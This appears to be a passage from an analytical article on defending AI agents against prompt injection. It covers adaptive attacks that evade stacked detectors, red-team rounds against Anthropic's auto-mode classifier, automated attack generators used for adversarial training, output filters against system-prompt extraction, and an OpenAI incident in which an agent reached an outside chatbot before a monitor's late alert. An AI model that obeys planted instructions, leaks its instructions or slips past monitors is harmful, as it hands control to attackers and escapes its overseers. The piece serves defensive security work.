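Multiplying the detectors' miss rates is even less reliable against an adaptive attacker. A miss rate is an average over the attacks in a test, but an adaptive attacker searches for texts that every detector misses. Adding a detector leaves fewer such texts, which may make the search longer, but the attacker needs only one. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors, and their attacks still worked. To measure the miss rate of a stack, a developer has to attack the whole stack at once.

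### Finding weaknesses and training on them

One remedy is for developers to have outside testers find attacks, then fix the detector and test it again. In a two-week trial for Anthropic, the safety research company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful ones, and Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

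The fix carried over to the unseen attacks, which are the better evidence because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would catch six of those and miss about two others, leaving a miss rate of nearly 8%.

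The improvement may not carry over to an attacker who responds to the fix. Anthropic does not report how the false-positive rate changed, or any further round in which Apollo wrote new attacks against the improved classifier. It cautions that the 7% comes from deliberately difficult attacks and does not describe real traffic.

Developers can also automate the search for attacks and train the agent on whatever it finds, but training on more attacks does not necessarily protect the agent better. He et al. used two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). After training on PISmith's attacks, the model fell to the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

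The comparison is between two trained models, so it does not show that training on attacks made the model easier to hijack than it was before. The researchers had chosen the test tasks because simple attacks succeeded on all of them against the original model. There were only 40 tasks, so the gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 41 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

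He et al. attribute the gap partly to repetition. An attack generator that is rewarded for one technique tends to reuse it in new words, which measures of variety based on wording don't detect. Their system, PIPETTE, breaks successful attacks into recurring components and gives an extra reward for successful attacks that the known components can't explain. It then trains the agent to ignore planted instructions while still using the legitimate information around them. After this training, attackers who revised each injection about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, and the hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more tasks without injections than the original (65% against 62%).

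These are strong results, but PIPETTE's developers ran the tests themselves. Meta SecAlign, an earlier model trained to resist injection, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% when Nasr and colleagues attacked it adaptively. PIPETTE's tests were better in that they included adaptive attacks, but an independent team might find others. The same lesson probably applies to training a detector, so a developer should count the different attack techniques in the training data as well as the examples, and keep searching for new techniques after each round of training.

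### A check in application code

Deep and colleagues compared nine configurations of their chatbot, including one with no defence. Only the configurations with an output filter never leaked the secret instructions. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from those instructions, and it worked alone and in combination with every other defence. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but it also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

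The result supports fixed rules because an attacker can try endless arguments on a model, but none of them changes whether a response contains a particular password. Code that checks responses also has only a short list of things to look for, while an input scan has to anticipate every way of asking for them.

The perfect score shows only that the code reliably blocks exact copies, because the filter and the scoring program both looked for exact text from the instructions. A response that paraphrased or encoded a secret would pass the filter and also count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

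The combination without the filter did not prevent every leak, but it reduced the damage considerably, more than the paper's conclusion suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10. Each exact secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of those responses contained one. When used alone, the same model-based defences all eventually reached scores of at least 0.9.

The experiment covered users trying to extract secrets, not agents hijacked by a stranger's text. Application code can enforce a boundary only if someone can state it precisely. For a mail assistant, the closest equivalent would be a rule that limits recipients, but that would also block legitimate mail to a new supplier.

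### A filter or a security boundary

Detectors can still help because many attackers are not persistent. Google's web scan found mostly crude injections, and BrowseSafe-Guard blocked nearly all injections that attackers had not revised, at a cost of about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. It also raised the average number of attempts persistent attackers made per task from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failure as 64 attempts. If a program alerts someone after a few blocked attempts and stops accepting messages from that sender, the extra attempts may be enough to expose the attack. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested but still call detectors a "useful—but limited" component of a defence.

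The case against relying on detectors is that a security boundary has to hold against the most capable attacker, and one successful attack may be enough to compromise a mailbox. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode reduces risk but does not eliminate it. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company told Rehberger that the mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary was operating-system isolation and control of network traffic. The 720 failed attacks in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic do not contradict this, because the testers had not adapted them to auto mode.

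An OpenAI incident described in the same post illustrates the difference. In September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent that had reached an outside chatbot, but the alert came about twelve minutes after the request went out. OpenAI concluded that blocking controls at either of two other layers would have prevented the access. A later review also found similar requests that the monitor had rated too low, partly because it treated an attempt that returned nothing useful as one that had failed to get out.

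Isolation also has limits. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom the post also cites, argues that agents need outside information to be useful, so any sandbox must leave a route open, and something has to check what passes through it.

The two readings are compatible if a detector can only remove permissions. A flag can stop a payment or limit the assistant to saved recipients, but a clean verdict should not allow anything the written rules forbid. An attacker who evades the detector then gains only the access the assistant already had. The developer can set that access on the assumption that the detector will miss the attack, and count whatever it catches as extra protection.
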